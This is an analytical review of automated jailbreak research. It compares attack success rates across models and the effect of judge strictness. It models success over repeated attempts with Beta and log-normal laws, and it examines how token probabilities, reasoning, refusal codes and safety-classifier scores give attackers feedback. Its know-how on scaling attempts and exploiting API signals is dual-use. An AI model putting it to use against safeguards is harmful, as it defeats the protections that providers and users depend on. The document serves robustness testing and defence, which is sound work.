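An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. An earlier version of the study had three judges, one of which confirmed 99–100% of the answers it was given and, according to Franco, effectively decided the vote alone. The new panel is stricter, but its judges are still uneven, confirming between 20% and 66.5% of the answers. If all five had to agree, the combined success rate for TAP and persuasion would fall from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8, from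 2.72% to 0.82% on Fable 5 and from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three at every threshold, but the other two switch places if one or two votes are enough, with Fable 5.1 doing slightly better than Opus 4.8.

Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from empty replies, which are failures for an attacker whatever their cause. It returned them to 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at similar rates on all three models: 10.1% on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion. But each model answered a different selection of prompts, and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered, so the adjusted rates are not directly comparable.

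The decline in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model. In TAP, that model also replaced the separate scorer that had guided the earlier searches. A better attacker could explain part of the rise in attack success, though probably not an 18-fold increase for one-shot persuasion.

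The absolute rates could be too low or too high. The judges saw only answers that the search's own scorer had flagged, so any successes the scorer missed were not counted. But Franco did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that surround a model in a finished product, and these would probably lower the rates.

RedDarwin's rate of 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 is about ten times the highest rate in the table. Stricter judging explains only a little of the gap, since TAP would have reached about 16% on Opus 4.8 even if every answer that the scorer flagged had counted. The models and requests also differ, and Ma and colleagues' requests could have been easier.

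The difference between the attacks is a more likely explanation. Franco ran TAP largely as published in 2023, with a small tree that allowed at most 24 calls per request, while RedDarwin's agent could pick from dozens of programs that had evolved against 2026 models. Nobody has run both attacks on the same model with the same judges, so the cause is uncertain. For now, Franco's figures are best read as success rates for small searches with an older method.

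### Why developers run the same searches

Developers want to find jailbreaks before attackers do, and an automated search can try thousands of requests that human testers would never reach. With ready-made software, neither developers nor attackers have to write the search themselves. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, list several free toolkits, including Microsoft's PyRIT, which contains TAP. Their company, Dreadnode, offers an agent that assembles attacks from a goal stated in plain language.

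The searches also supply training data. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to ignore prompt injections. GPT-5.6 resisted one family of attacks 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition, its attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red had also found more working attacks than the competition's human entrants, although the researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

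Developers need to test each new version of a model because results from the previous version may no longer hold. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while one-shot persuasion became far more effective overall.

### When a search finds nothing

A single confirmed jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it has none. In Franco's study, one-shot persuasion produced no confirmed jailbreaks in roughly 730 cybersecurity requests to Fable 5. The same attack had worked 51 times on Opus 4.8, so the attack itself was not broken and Fable 5 was better at resisting it. Zero successes in 730 attempts suggests that the attack's true success rate on similar requests is below about 0.4%, but TAP, a different attack, found four jailbreaks on the same requests.

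The result therefore applies only to a particular attack, with its own attacker model, judge and budget. Any of these can make a search fail. Chao and colleagues found that the judge they chose for PAIR missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators had identified. A search with such a judge may find a jailbreak but record it as a failure. A reinforcement-learning attacker may also fail because it never receives a first reward to learn from.

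Developers who test only published attacks can also underestimate the danger, because a failed attack may need only a revision to work. Ma and colleagues' agent improved 44 of the 47 published attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3% on the development models. One attack went from 0.5% to 60.5%. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the system kept a revision only if it did better on the same requests used for the final score. But on new requests and three new models, the best revised attacks still averaged 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best originals.

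Training a model against one automated search may not protect it from another. GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red's prompt injections well in July 2026, but in October Ma and colleagues reported jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 of their requests. The two results are compatible because a model that ignores instructions hidden in a web page may still help its own user with a forbidden request. Wallace and colleagues had also said that GPT-Red received less training on jailbreaks.

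*Claudini* proposes raising the standard for claims of robustness by requiring that a defence first survive an agent that rewrites its own attacks. The developer of a closed model is in the best position to run that test. It has the weights, so it can use gradient attacks that outsiders cannot, and it can switch off its filters to see whether the model resists without them.

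## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attack that makes a hundred attempts has a hundred chances to succeed by chance, so some of the success of PAIR, TAP and the coding agents comes from repeated attempts alone. A refinement loop is worth its complexity only if it beats an attacker who repeats the same step and learns nothing. A short calculation gives that attacker's success rate.

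### Repeating without learning

Suppose that one attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Researchers write ASR@N for the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt on every request has an independent 20% chance of success, ASR@1 is 20% and ASR@10 is 89%.

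But some requests are harder than others. If half of them have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0, ASR@1 is still 20%, but ASR@10 is only about 50% and further attempts add almost nothing. For a given average p, variation between requests always lowers ASR@N when N is above 1, because most easy requests succeed within a few attempts and extra attempts rarely succeed on the hard ones.

To predict ASR@N we therefore need the whole distribution of p. A common choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises its second exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average is a ratio of two normalising constants:

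1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a) for large N.

Here B is the beta function and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unbroken share falls as a power of N (a power law). This is because N attempts break most requests with p well above 1/N and few with p well below it, and under a Beta distribution the share of requests with p below 1/N shrinks roughly as N^(−a).

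The table compares three sets of requests that all have an average p of 0.2:

| Attempts | All requests have p = 0.2 | Half have 0.4, half have 0 | Beta with a = 0.4, b = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 82% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 93% |

A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these sets. In the last column, a tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unbroken share to about 40% of its previous size, because 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4.

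### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) turned this baseline into an attack. Its program makes small random changes to the surface of a request, sends each version to the target and has a classifier check the answer. It stops at the first harmful answer or when the budget runs out. The classifier's result does not affect the next version, so the attack proposes and scores versions but does not refine them.

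"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests and succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers read every answer that the classifier flagged, but they also counted answers that gave only part of the forbidden help. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending the plain request once worked for 0.6% of requests, and trying 100 versions worked for 41%. If all requests had been equally hard, the success rate would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to more than 99% after 1,000. It reached only 78% after 10,000, so the requests must have varied a great deal in difficulty.

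With 500 attempts on text, randomly changing the request produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as resending it unchanged. But a version that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so success also depended partly on the randomness with which a model chooses its words.

Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR@N) fell roughly as a power of N. When ASR@N is close to 1, this is nearly the same as the power law above. From the first 1,000 text attempts, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

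### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Two years later, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explained the pattern with the Beta distribution and built an estimator on it. A tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. The method then finds the a and b that make those counts most likely, and extrapolates from the success rate already observed:

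1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

If 100 attempts break half the requests and a is 0.4, for example, 1,000 attempts should break about 80%.

The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N as its true p, is inaccurate for hard requests. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its observed rate is 0, so its predicted success rate is 0 for any N, even if its true p is 0.5%. Feng and colleagues compared this method with their own on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 100 attempts to predict ASR@1000. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for their method.

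The same data show that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows, so a developer who tests only single attempts may misjudge which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 Mini, Best-of-N, which changes the text at random, did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. Best-of-N had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

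The formula can also give the budget needed for a chosen success rate. For one combination, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and it took 484. (The paper states that a small a makes success grow quickly with N, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

### The dispute over the power law

The Beta estimate was too low in nine of those 12 combinations, though the errors were mostly small. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. Both results would make sense if the unbroken share falls faster than a power law.

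Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent of the power law keeps rising as N grows. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across requests, so p is log-normal. This distribution has far fewer requests with an extremely small p than a Beta distribution does, which is why the exponent keeps rising. In a test on 400 harmful requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

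Biroli fitted both the log-normal and Beta models on up to 100 variations per request and extrapolated to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the log-normal predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta predictions were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen model, the two sets of predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

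In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) argue that if even the safest request keeps some minimum chance p of an unsafe answer, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts must eventually fall exponentially, like (1 − p)^N. They found this faster decline when they used a strong attack on a weakly defended model, such as Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger OpenAI model still followed a power law under attack.

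Biroli offers a more mundane explanation. Any benchmark has a finite number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that request and falls exponentially, whatever the wider population of requests looks like. Larger random subsets of the 400 requests followed the log-normal curve for longer before departing from it, as expected if this explanation is correct.

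The evidence against the power law is good but narrow. It comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an API customer cannot do. Results from a smaller test with changes to the text had the same structure. The main judge was also poor, since people who checked its verdicts on one model agreed with only 14% of its harmful labels. Biroli repeated the extrapolation with a stricter judge, whose labels people accepted 79% of the time, and the log-normal version still predicted best.

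The choice of curve matters little when a provider extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000. It matters more at 10,000, where a power law fitted to small numbers of attempts can make a model look safer than it is.

### When a hundred attempts are really one

The formulas assume that attempts are independent, and an experiment can break this assumption without anyone noticing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fault in its own experiments. One attack rewrote each request in a fixed way, so all 100 prompts for a request were identical, and the target was set to choose its words without randomness. The 100 answers differed only through small irregularities in batch processing, so the researchers had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times.

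They reran everything with the target's randomness switched on. They also recommend checking each run by counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. In the corrected experiments, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio can indicate a fault, but it can also occur when a filter blocks everything and returns the same refusal each time.

Repeated independent attempts also reveal weaknesses that an average block rate hides. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B. In one, SAGE, the target model itself checks the request before answering, while the other uses a separate classifier. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet after 100 attempts per request, at least one attempt had got past SAGE for 12 of 100 requests, and past the classifier for 10.

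The calculation with varying p explains this. Assuming that every attempt that got past the defence succeeded, the classifier's failures amount to about 44% of the attempts on each of ten requests, and SAGE's to less than 2% on each of 12. Against an attacker with 100 attempts, the two defences are about equally good, although SAGE's failure rate per attempt is 22 times lower.

The judge's errors also accumulate. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 harmless answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had judges assess each jailbreak ten times and counted it only if every verdict was "harmful", which lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. When they removed the randomness from the judge's output, requiring ten verdicts did not lower the rates, but such a judge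 can still make the same mistake every time.

### Does feedback help?

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the probes as a defence and compared adapting an attack with repeating it. They gave an attacker model up to ten turns to get a harmful answer past a monitor. After each turn, the attacker could see its earlier attempts, whether each had passed the monitor, and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests about cyberattacks.

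The comparison uses the share of the 20 first turns that succeeded on a request as p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attacker who makes T fresh starts and ignores every result then has a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^T. Averaged over the 100 requests, fresh starts had a higher success rate than adapting over the same number of turns, for every T above 1.

If anything, the method underestimated how often repetition succeeds. It treated a request that failed on all 20 first turns as impossible to break by repeating, although the request's true p may have been a few per cent. Feng and colleagues' obvious method makes the same error.

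Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repeating the first turn still worked better than adapting. Adapting did better only when the attacker also saw three random successful and failed attempts from other runs, and then by a negligible margin.

Some studies that seem to favour feedback did not compare it with repetition. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success when an attacker could adapt over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to adaptation. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The requests probably varied in difficulty, which would make the true figure for repetition lower. Adaptation may therefore have helped, but the two percentages alone cannot show whether it did.

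Franco's study of Anthropic models has a similar gap, because it compared TAP searches of up to 24 calls with a single persuasive rewording rather than 24. The DeepMind researchers point out that the PAIR paper also did not compare its method with repeating the first step. PAIR already relies partly on repetition, since it uses 30 parallel starts.

### A comparison with equal budgets

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five published attacks under the same conditions. All five spread a harmful request over a conversation, and the target could see its own earlier replies. The researchers first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and then allowed all of them at most ten exchanges and no restarts. They also replaced each attack's own judge with a panel of three that had to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

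| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The attack that had appeared strongest fell to third place, and Crescendo rose from last to second. The smaller budget eliminated almost half of Chain of Attack's success, and the stricter judges eliminated most of the rest. Foot-In-The-Door's success had depended mainly on a lenient judge.

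X-Teaming and Crescendo, the two best attacks under equal conditions, write each message after reading the target's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. This is evidence that this kind of feedback helps, though the attacks also differ in other ways. When the researchers swapped parts between attacks, the part that writes the messages made the largest difference. The part that repairs a failed message, which is closest to a refinement loop, brought only moderate gains.

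They also tested whether an attacker needs several strategies. Crescendo's message writer, run repeatedly with one fixed strategy and some randomness, reached a high success rate within a few runs. X-Teaming's writer, which used a new strategy in each run, improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. Repetition worked well here too, but each repetition was a whole conversation that responded to the target.

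### What could reconcile the results

Adapting an attack after a failure works better than starting fresh only if the failure makes the next attempt more likely to succeed than a fresh one. Several conditions could determine whether it does, and no study has yet varied them all together.

How much adaptation adds to plain repetition depends partly on how difficult the requests are. The DeepMind attacker succeeded on 20% of first turns. Repetition soon breaks any request with that high a chance of success per attempt, so adaptation can add little. When the chance is near zero, repetition achieves almost nothing, and an attacker has to find a different approach. But such requests produce only failures, and the attacker can learn only as much as each answer reveals.

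Feedback may also make the attempts too similar. A model that reads its own failed prompt may produce small variations on a bad idea, while a fresh attempt can start from a better one. GEPA had this problem when it always built on its current best prompt, and sampling from a wider set doubled its gain. The small benefit the DeepMind attacker got from other runs' attempts fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

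The attacker's ability probably matters as well. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. One plausible explanation is that a weak attacker cannot use the feedback because it cannot work out why a strong model refused. The study did not test this, since it did not compare adapting attempts to feedback with simply repeating them.

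The clearest gains come from using feedback to improve the attack before it starts. AlphaEvolve's new instructions raised the DeepMind attacker's average first-turn success across requests by 6 percentage points. RedDarwin's programs had evolved over thousands of earlier runs before an agent used them with ten calls per request. Both searches gave many later attempts a better starting point, so even an attacker who then only repeated attempts would do better.

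Starting from a better prompt can help an attacker more than making many more attempts. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Best-of-N alone, but only 274 to reach the same rate when they combined it with another published jailbreak. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, 100 random variations of the text succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B protected by SAGE. With a different way of encoding the request, 100 attempts succeeded on 67%, though only 24% gave operationally useful detail.

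For these reasons, the DeepMind result shows only that one attacker gained nothing from adapting within a request, on fairly easy requests. It does not prove that refinement loops are useless. DeepMind also reported how well the first step does when repeated with the same budget, a standard that most papers on adaptive attacks have not met.

### Counting the cost

Comparing attacks at equal budgets requires a common unit, and researchers disagree about which to use. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts every arithmetic operation in an attack, including those of the attacker's own models and the judge. This measures computation fairly, but an attacker who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet counts as using none. The paper responds that developers tend to patch such jailbreaks quickly.

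In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four kinds of attack by the computing power they used: gradient methods, self-refinement, sampling and genetic algorithms. Attacks that rewrite prompts used computing power more efficiently than gradient methods. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

Computing power matters to the attacker, but a provider sees only the calls to its own model. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count those calls, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Their measure, ASR_STEP, gives a failed attack 0 and a successful one

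1 − c × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the most the attack could make, and c sets the size of the penalty. They used c = 0.2, so a success always scores at least 0.8. The final figure is the average over all requests.

The tests used three small open models and compared PAIR with a gradient attack called GCG and a one-shot persuasive rewording. The penalty for cycles used lowered PAIR's success rates from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. Each drop is exactly one-fifth of the original rate, the largest penalty possible, because PAIR used its whole budget of 20 cycles every time. The penalty therefore can't be used to tell how quickly PAIR found its successes.

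The measure also divides calls by each attack's own limit. An attack that uses all of its 20 calls is penalized as much as one that uses all of its 250, so scores for different methods are not comparable. Using the same N for every attack would fix this, but the choice of c would still be arbitrary.

In the plain results, the single rewording succeeded on about 16%, 25% and 61% of requests, close to PAIR's 17%, 31% and 60%. On these models, 20 cycles of refinement gained at most 6 percentage points over one attempt. A table of success rates that left out the number of attempts would hide how little the extra attempts added.

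A curve of ASR@N against the number of calls avoids the need for a penalty. Readers can then compare attacks at whatever budget they think realistic, and a provider can add its own chance of detection. Suppose each call succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the provider closes the account with probability d. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of losing the attacker the account (d), an attack with a 20% chance of working per attempt (p) succeeds before that happens 96% of the time, while one with a 0.1% chance does so only 9% of the time. With 10,000 calls and no detection, both would have a measured success rate of nearly 100%.

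## What an API's responses tell the attacker

If every call adds to the risk of losing an account, an attacker will want to learn as much as possible from each one. The loop gets its feedback from the API's response, which often contains more than an answer or a refusal.

The wording of a refusal may show which part of the request triggered it, and an error code may show that a separate filter stopped the request. Some APIs return token probabilities, which are the chances the model gave each possible next word or piece of a word. Some show the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or a safety classifier's numerical scores. A slower reply can also suggest that extra checks ran.

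Extra outputs such as token probabilities matter most when every attempt fails. Suppose a model refuses two prompts in identical words, but would comply with one 1% of the time and with the other almost never. An attacker who sees only text needs about a hundred calls before the better prompt works once. Token probabilities could show the difference after one call for each prompt.

### Measuring a reply in bits

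Information theory offers a common unit for these signals. The mutual information between a reply and a hidden fact is the average amount by which the reply reduces uncertainty about that fact:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T | Z).

Here T is the hidden fact and Z is what the attacker sees. H(T) is the attacker's uncertainty about T before seeing Z, and H(T | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

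Suppose a shop's chatbot may or may not have permission to offer discounts, and a customer thinks both equally likely. A reply that always gives the answer away carries 1 bit about the permission. A hint that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03. These figures come from 1 − h(q), where q is the hint's error rate and

h(q) = −q log2(q) − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

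is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of an event with probability q. A long reply that would have been the same in either case carries nothing about the permission, whatever else it contains.

By the same arithmetic, a strong safeguard gives a loop little information per attempt. If 1% of attempts get through, a bare yes or no carries h(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, because the attacker could nearly always have guessed the result.

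### A thousand calls or a few dozen

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much different kinds of response help an attacker. They used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks aimed to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden system prompt, or recover articles that the researchers had made it unlearn. They tried only jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1.

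Each attack ran at four levels of disclosure: answer text alone, text with token probabilities, text with reasoning, and all three. Two adaptive methods, PAIR and a version of GCG, used each response to choose the next prompt. A third method repeatedly asked the target to paraphrase the request and used only whether the attack had succeeded. Each attack could make at most 2,000 calls.

With answer text alone, the attacker needed about a thousand calls. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. If a provider watched for attacks and each call carried a 1% risk of losing the account, an attacker would get through 30 calls 74% of the time, 100 calls 37% of the time, and 1,000 calls less than once in 20,000 tries.

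Kaneko and Baldwin also trained a small language model to estimate how many bits each kind of response carried about the attack's success. In the adaptive attacks, doubling the estimated information halved the number of calls. On logarithmic axes, an exact inverse relation has a slope of −1, and the fitted slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. The paraphrasing attack needed far more calls, and its slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, as one would expect from an attack that doesn't use the extra information.

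### An error in the theorem

Kaneko and Baldwin explain the inverse relation with a theorem. Suppose an attacker wants to determine T with an error probability of at most ε, and no query yields more than I bits about T. According to the theorem, the attacker needs at least

log2(1/ε) / I

queries. This is wrong for a yes-or-no target. If one reply reveals the target exactly, then I = 1 and a single query is enough, with no chance of error. Yet for ε = 0.001 the formula gives a minimum of ten. The attacker would have to collect ten bits about a fact that contains only one.

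The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For an evenly split yes-or-no target, an attacker who errs with probability ε can have at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty left. The replies must therefore have supplied at least 1 − h(ε) bits, so the attacker needs at least

(1 − h(ε)) / I

queries. For ε = 0.001 this is 0.989/I, which fits the example. Kaneko and Baldwin put a looser limit of log2(1/ε) on the remaining uncertainty, about 10 bits here, and then treat that limit as the amount that the replies have to supply. A looser limit on what remains cannot increase what the replies must supply, so the last step of the proof does not follow.

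When the replies are noisy, greater certainty does take more queries, and the number grows roughly with log2(1/ε), but the theorem sets the minimum too high. Suppose each of the chatbot's replies is an independent hint with a 60% chance of being right, and the customer keeps asking until one answer leads the other by 18. This takes about 90 replies on average and gives the wrong result less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem's minimum for this case is 343 replies, while the corrected bound is 34.

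For a long hidden text, such as a system prompt, the formula gives a lower bound that is valid but far too low. If there are 2^1000 equally likely texts, Fano's inequality implies that an attacker needs nearly 1,000/I queries, as Kaneko and Baldwin correctly derive. But their experiments estimated the information about whether an attack had succeeded, not about the hidden text, so this result does not support the theorem as they applied it.

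The minimum number of queries is still inversely proportional to I after the correction, so halving the information per reply doubles it. The correction also does not affect the measured numbers of calls, because they did not depend on the theorem. But a provider should not use the formula to calculate how many queries it can safely allow.

### Weak points in the experiment

A jailbreak counted as successful when OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, flagged the answer under any category of harm. Such a classifier detects text that looks harmful but does not check whether instructions would work. The search also stopped at the first flag, so a single false alarm would end it early and make the attack appear to need fewer attempts than it really does.

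The estimates of information are harder to interpret than the numbers of calls. In the jailbreak tests, the success label came from running the classifier on the model's answer. The text of the answer therefore determines the label, and probabilities or reasoning cannot add information about it. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that they added about half a bit per query. The increase may reflect how easily their small model could recognise success from each kind of response. An attacker also wants to find a prompt that works, which is a different problem from learning whether the last one did.

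The researchers obtained reasoning from GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 by telling the models to think step by step. This instruction changes how the models answer as well as what they disclose, and either change could have made the attack easier.

It is also unclear what counted as a call. When token probabilities were unavailable, the researchers' version of GCG estimated them from repeated answers. Testing many small changes to a prompt this way could use up 2,000 calls quickly.

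The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. The results section reports that probabilities and reasoning together cut the number of queries by a factor of about ten, but the conclusion gives a range of ten to a hundred. The conclusion also describes a fall from "thousands" of queries, although the limit was 2,000. The experiment is reasonable evidence that adaptive attacks need fewer queries when responses are richer, but the exact reduction is uncertain, especially for models as strong as those of late 2026.

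### Token probabilities and reasoning in late 2026

The simplest defence is to withhold token probabilities, and OpenAI already does so for its strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the API does not support token probabilities while a model is reasoning, and customers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers can turn it off on some cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as models that always reason, so under the same rule they would not provide probabilities either.

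Google seems to have made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, one developer, J_Kvt, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold their current models' raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's older guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but customers who needed it from Claude 4 models had to ask the sales team. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the full reasoning. Customers can request a summary written by a separate model, and the API may refuse requests that try to get the model to reveal its reasoning in the answer. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers similarly receive an encrypted record of the reasoning and sometimes a summary.

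OpenAI also offers reasoning summaries, though for some models it may verify the customer's organisation first. It reports exactly how many tokens the model used for reasoning, which shows how long the hidden text is.

Providers also have reasons for these restrictions besides preventing jailbreaks. For example, OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to another family of models, partly to hinder distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

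Kaneko and Baldwin compared full reasoning with none, so their results don't show how much a summary of the reasoning helps an attacker. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas. If those include the reason for a refusal, a summary may give the attacker what they need. A provider could reduce this risk by omitting the summary only when the model refuses.

### Refusals have become more informative

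Error messages, by contrast, now reveal more. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stopped an answer, the customer used to receive only a refusal code, according to an early version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic now adds the policy category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation.

The response format also shows which safeguard stopped a request, so the attacker could concentrate on that one. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, the classifier's arrive as a code, and failed input checks produce an error. If the three were equally likely, knowing which one acted would give the attacker up to 1.6 bits of information.

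Other providers give similar details. An Azure error names the category that triggered the filter, according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a specific error code for suspicious cybersecurity requests. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can receive this code partway through an answer.

A delay can also give the attacker a signal. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, then either send it or stop the request without showing any of it. The caller can notice the pause even if the answer arrives. But the signal is weak, since OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* notes that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

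To make refusals uniform, a provider would have to return the same message in the same format, after a similar delay, whichever safeguard acted. It would also have to replace the model's own refusals, which often explain the problem to an innocent user and suggest an alternative. A smaller change would be to merge the codes for the most dangerous subjects and keep detailed messages elsewhere.

### Scores from safety classifiers

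A numerical score is more useful to a refinement loop than a category because it can show whether a small change helped. A filter that only passes or blocks a text supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. A score from 0 to 1, rounded to one decimal place, has 11 possible values and can supply up to about 3.5 bits.

According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google can return scores for both the probability and the severity of harm in an answer, covering hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Google says the scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample responses show many more digits. Customers get the scores only through Google's Agent Platform, and only if they turn on the filters, which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models.

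The risk from these scores is limited because a customer who can turn a filter off doesn't need to find a way past it. Google's compulsory filters, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, return a code but no score.

An attacker could still use the optional scores as a free judge. OpenAI's moderation scores could be used the same way, since they are also free and OpenAI can return them with a model's answer without blocking the answer. But anyone can run their own judge, so withdrawing these services would hurt the developers who rely on them more than it would hurt attackers. Providers should instead withhold the scores of any safeguard that the customer cannot turn off.

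### What developers and researchers lose

Developers had ordinary uses for the signals that providers have withdrawn. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes using token probabilities as a cheap measure of confidence when a model sorts text into categories. Participants in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, discuss losing that measure and ask what could replace it. A developer can instead ask the model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, but has to pay for every call.

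Hidden reasoning makes errors harder to trace. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers protested when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and noted that very few users of the Gemini app read the reasoning. That is fair for the app, but a developer whose program has failed may need to see which step went wrong. Google's team acknowledged that raw reasoning had value for developers.

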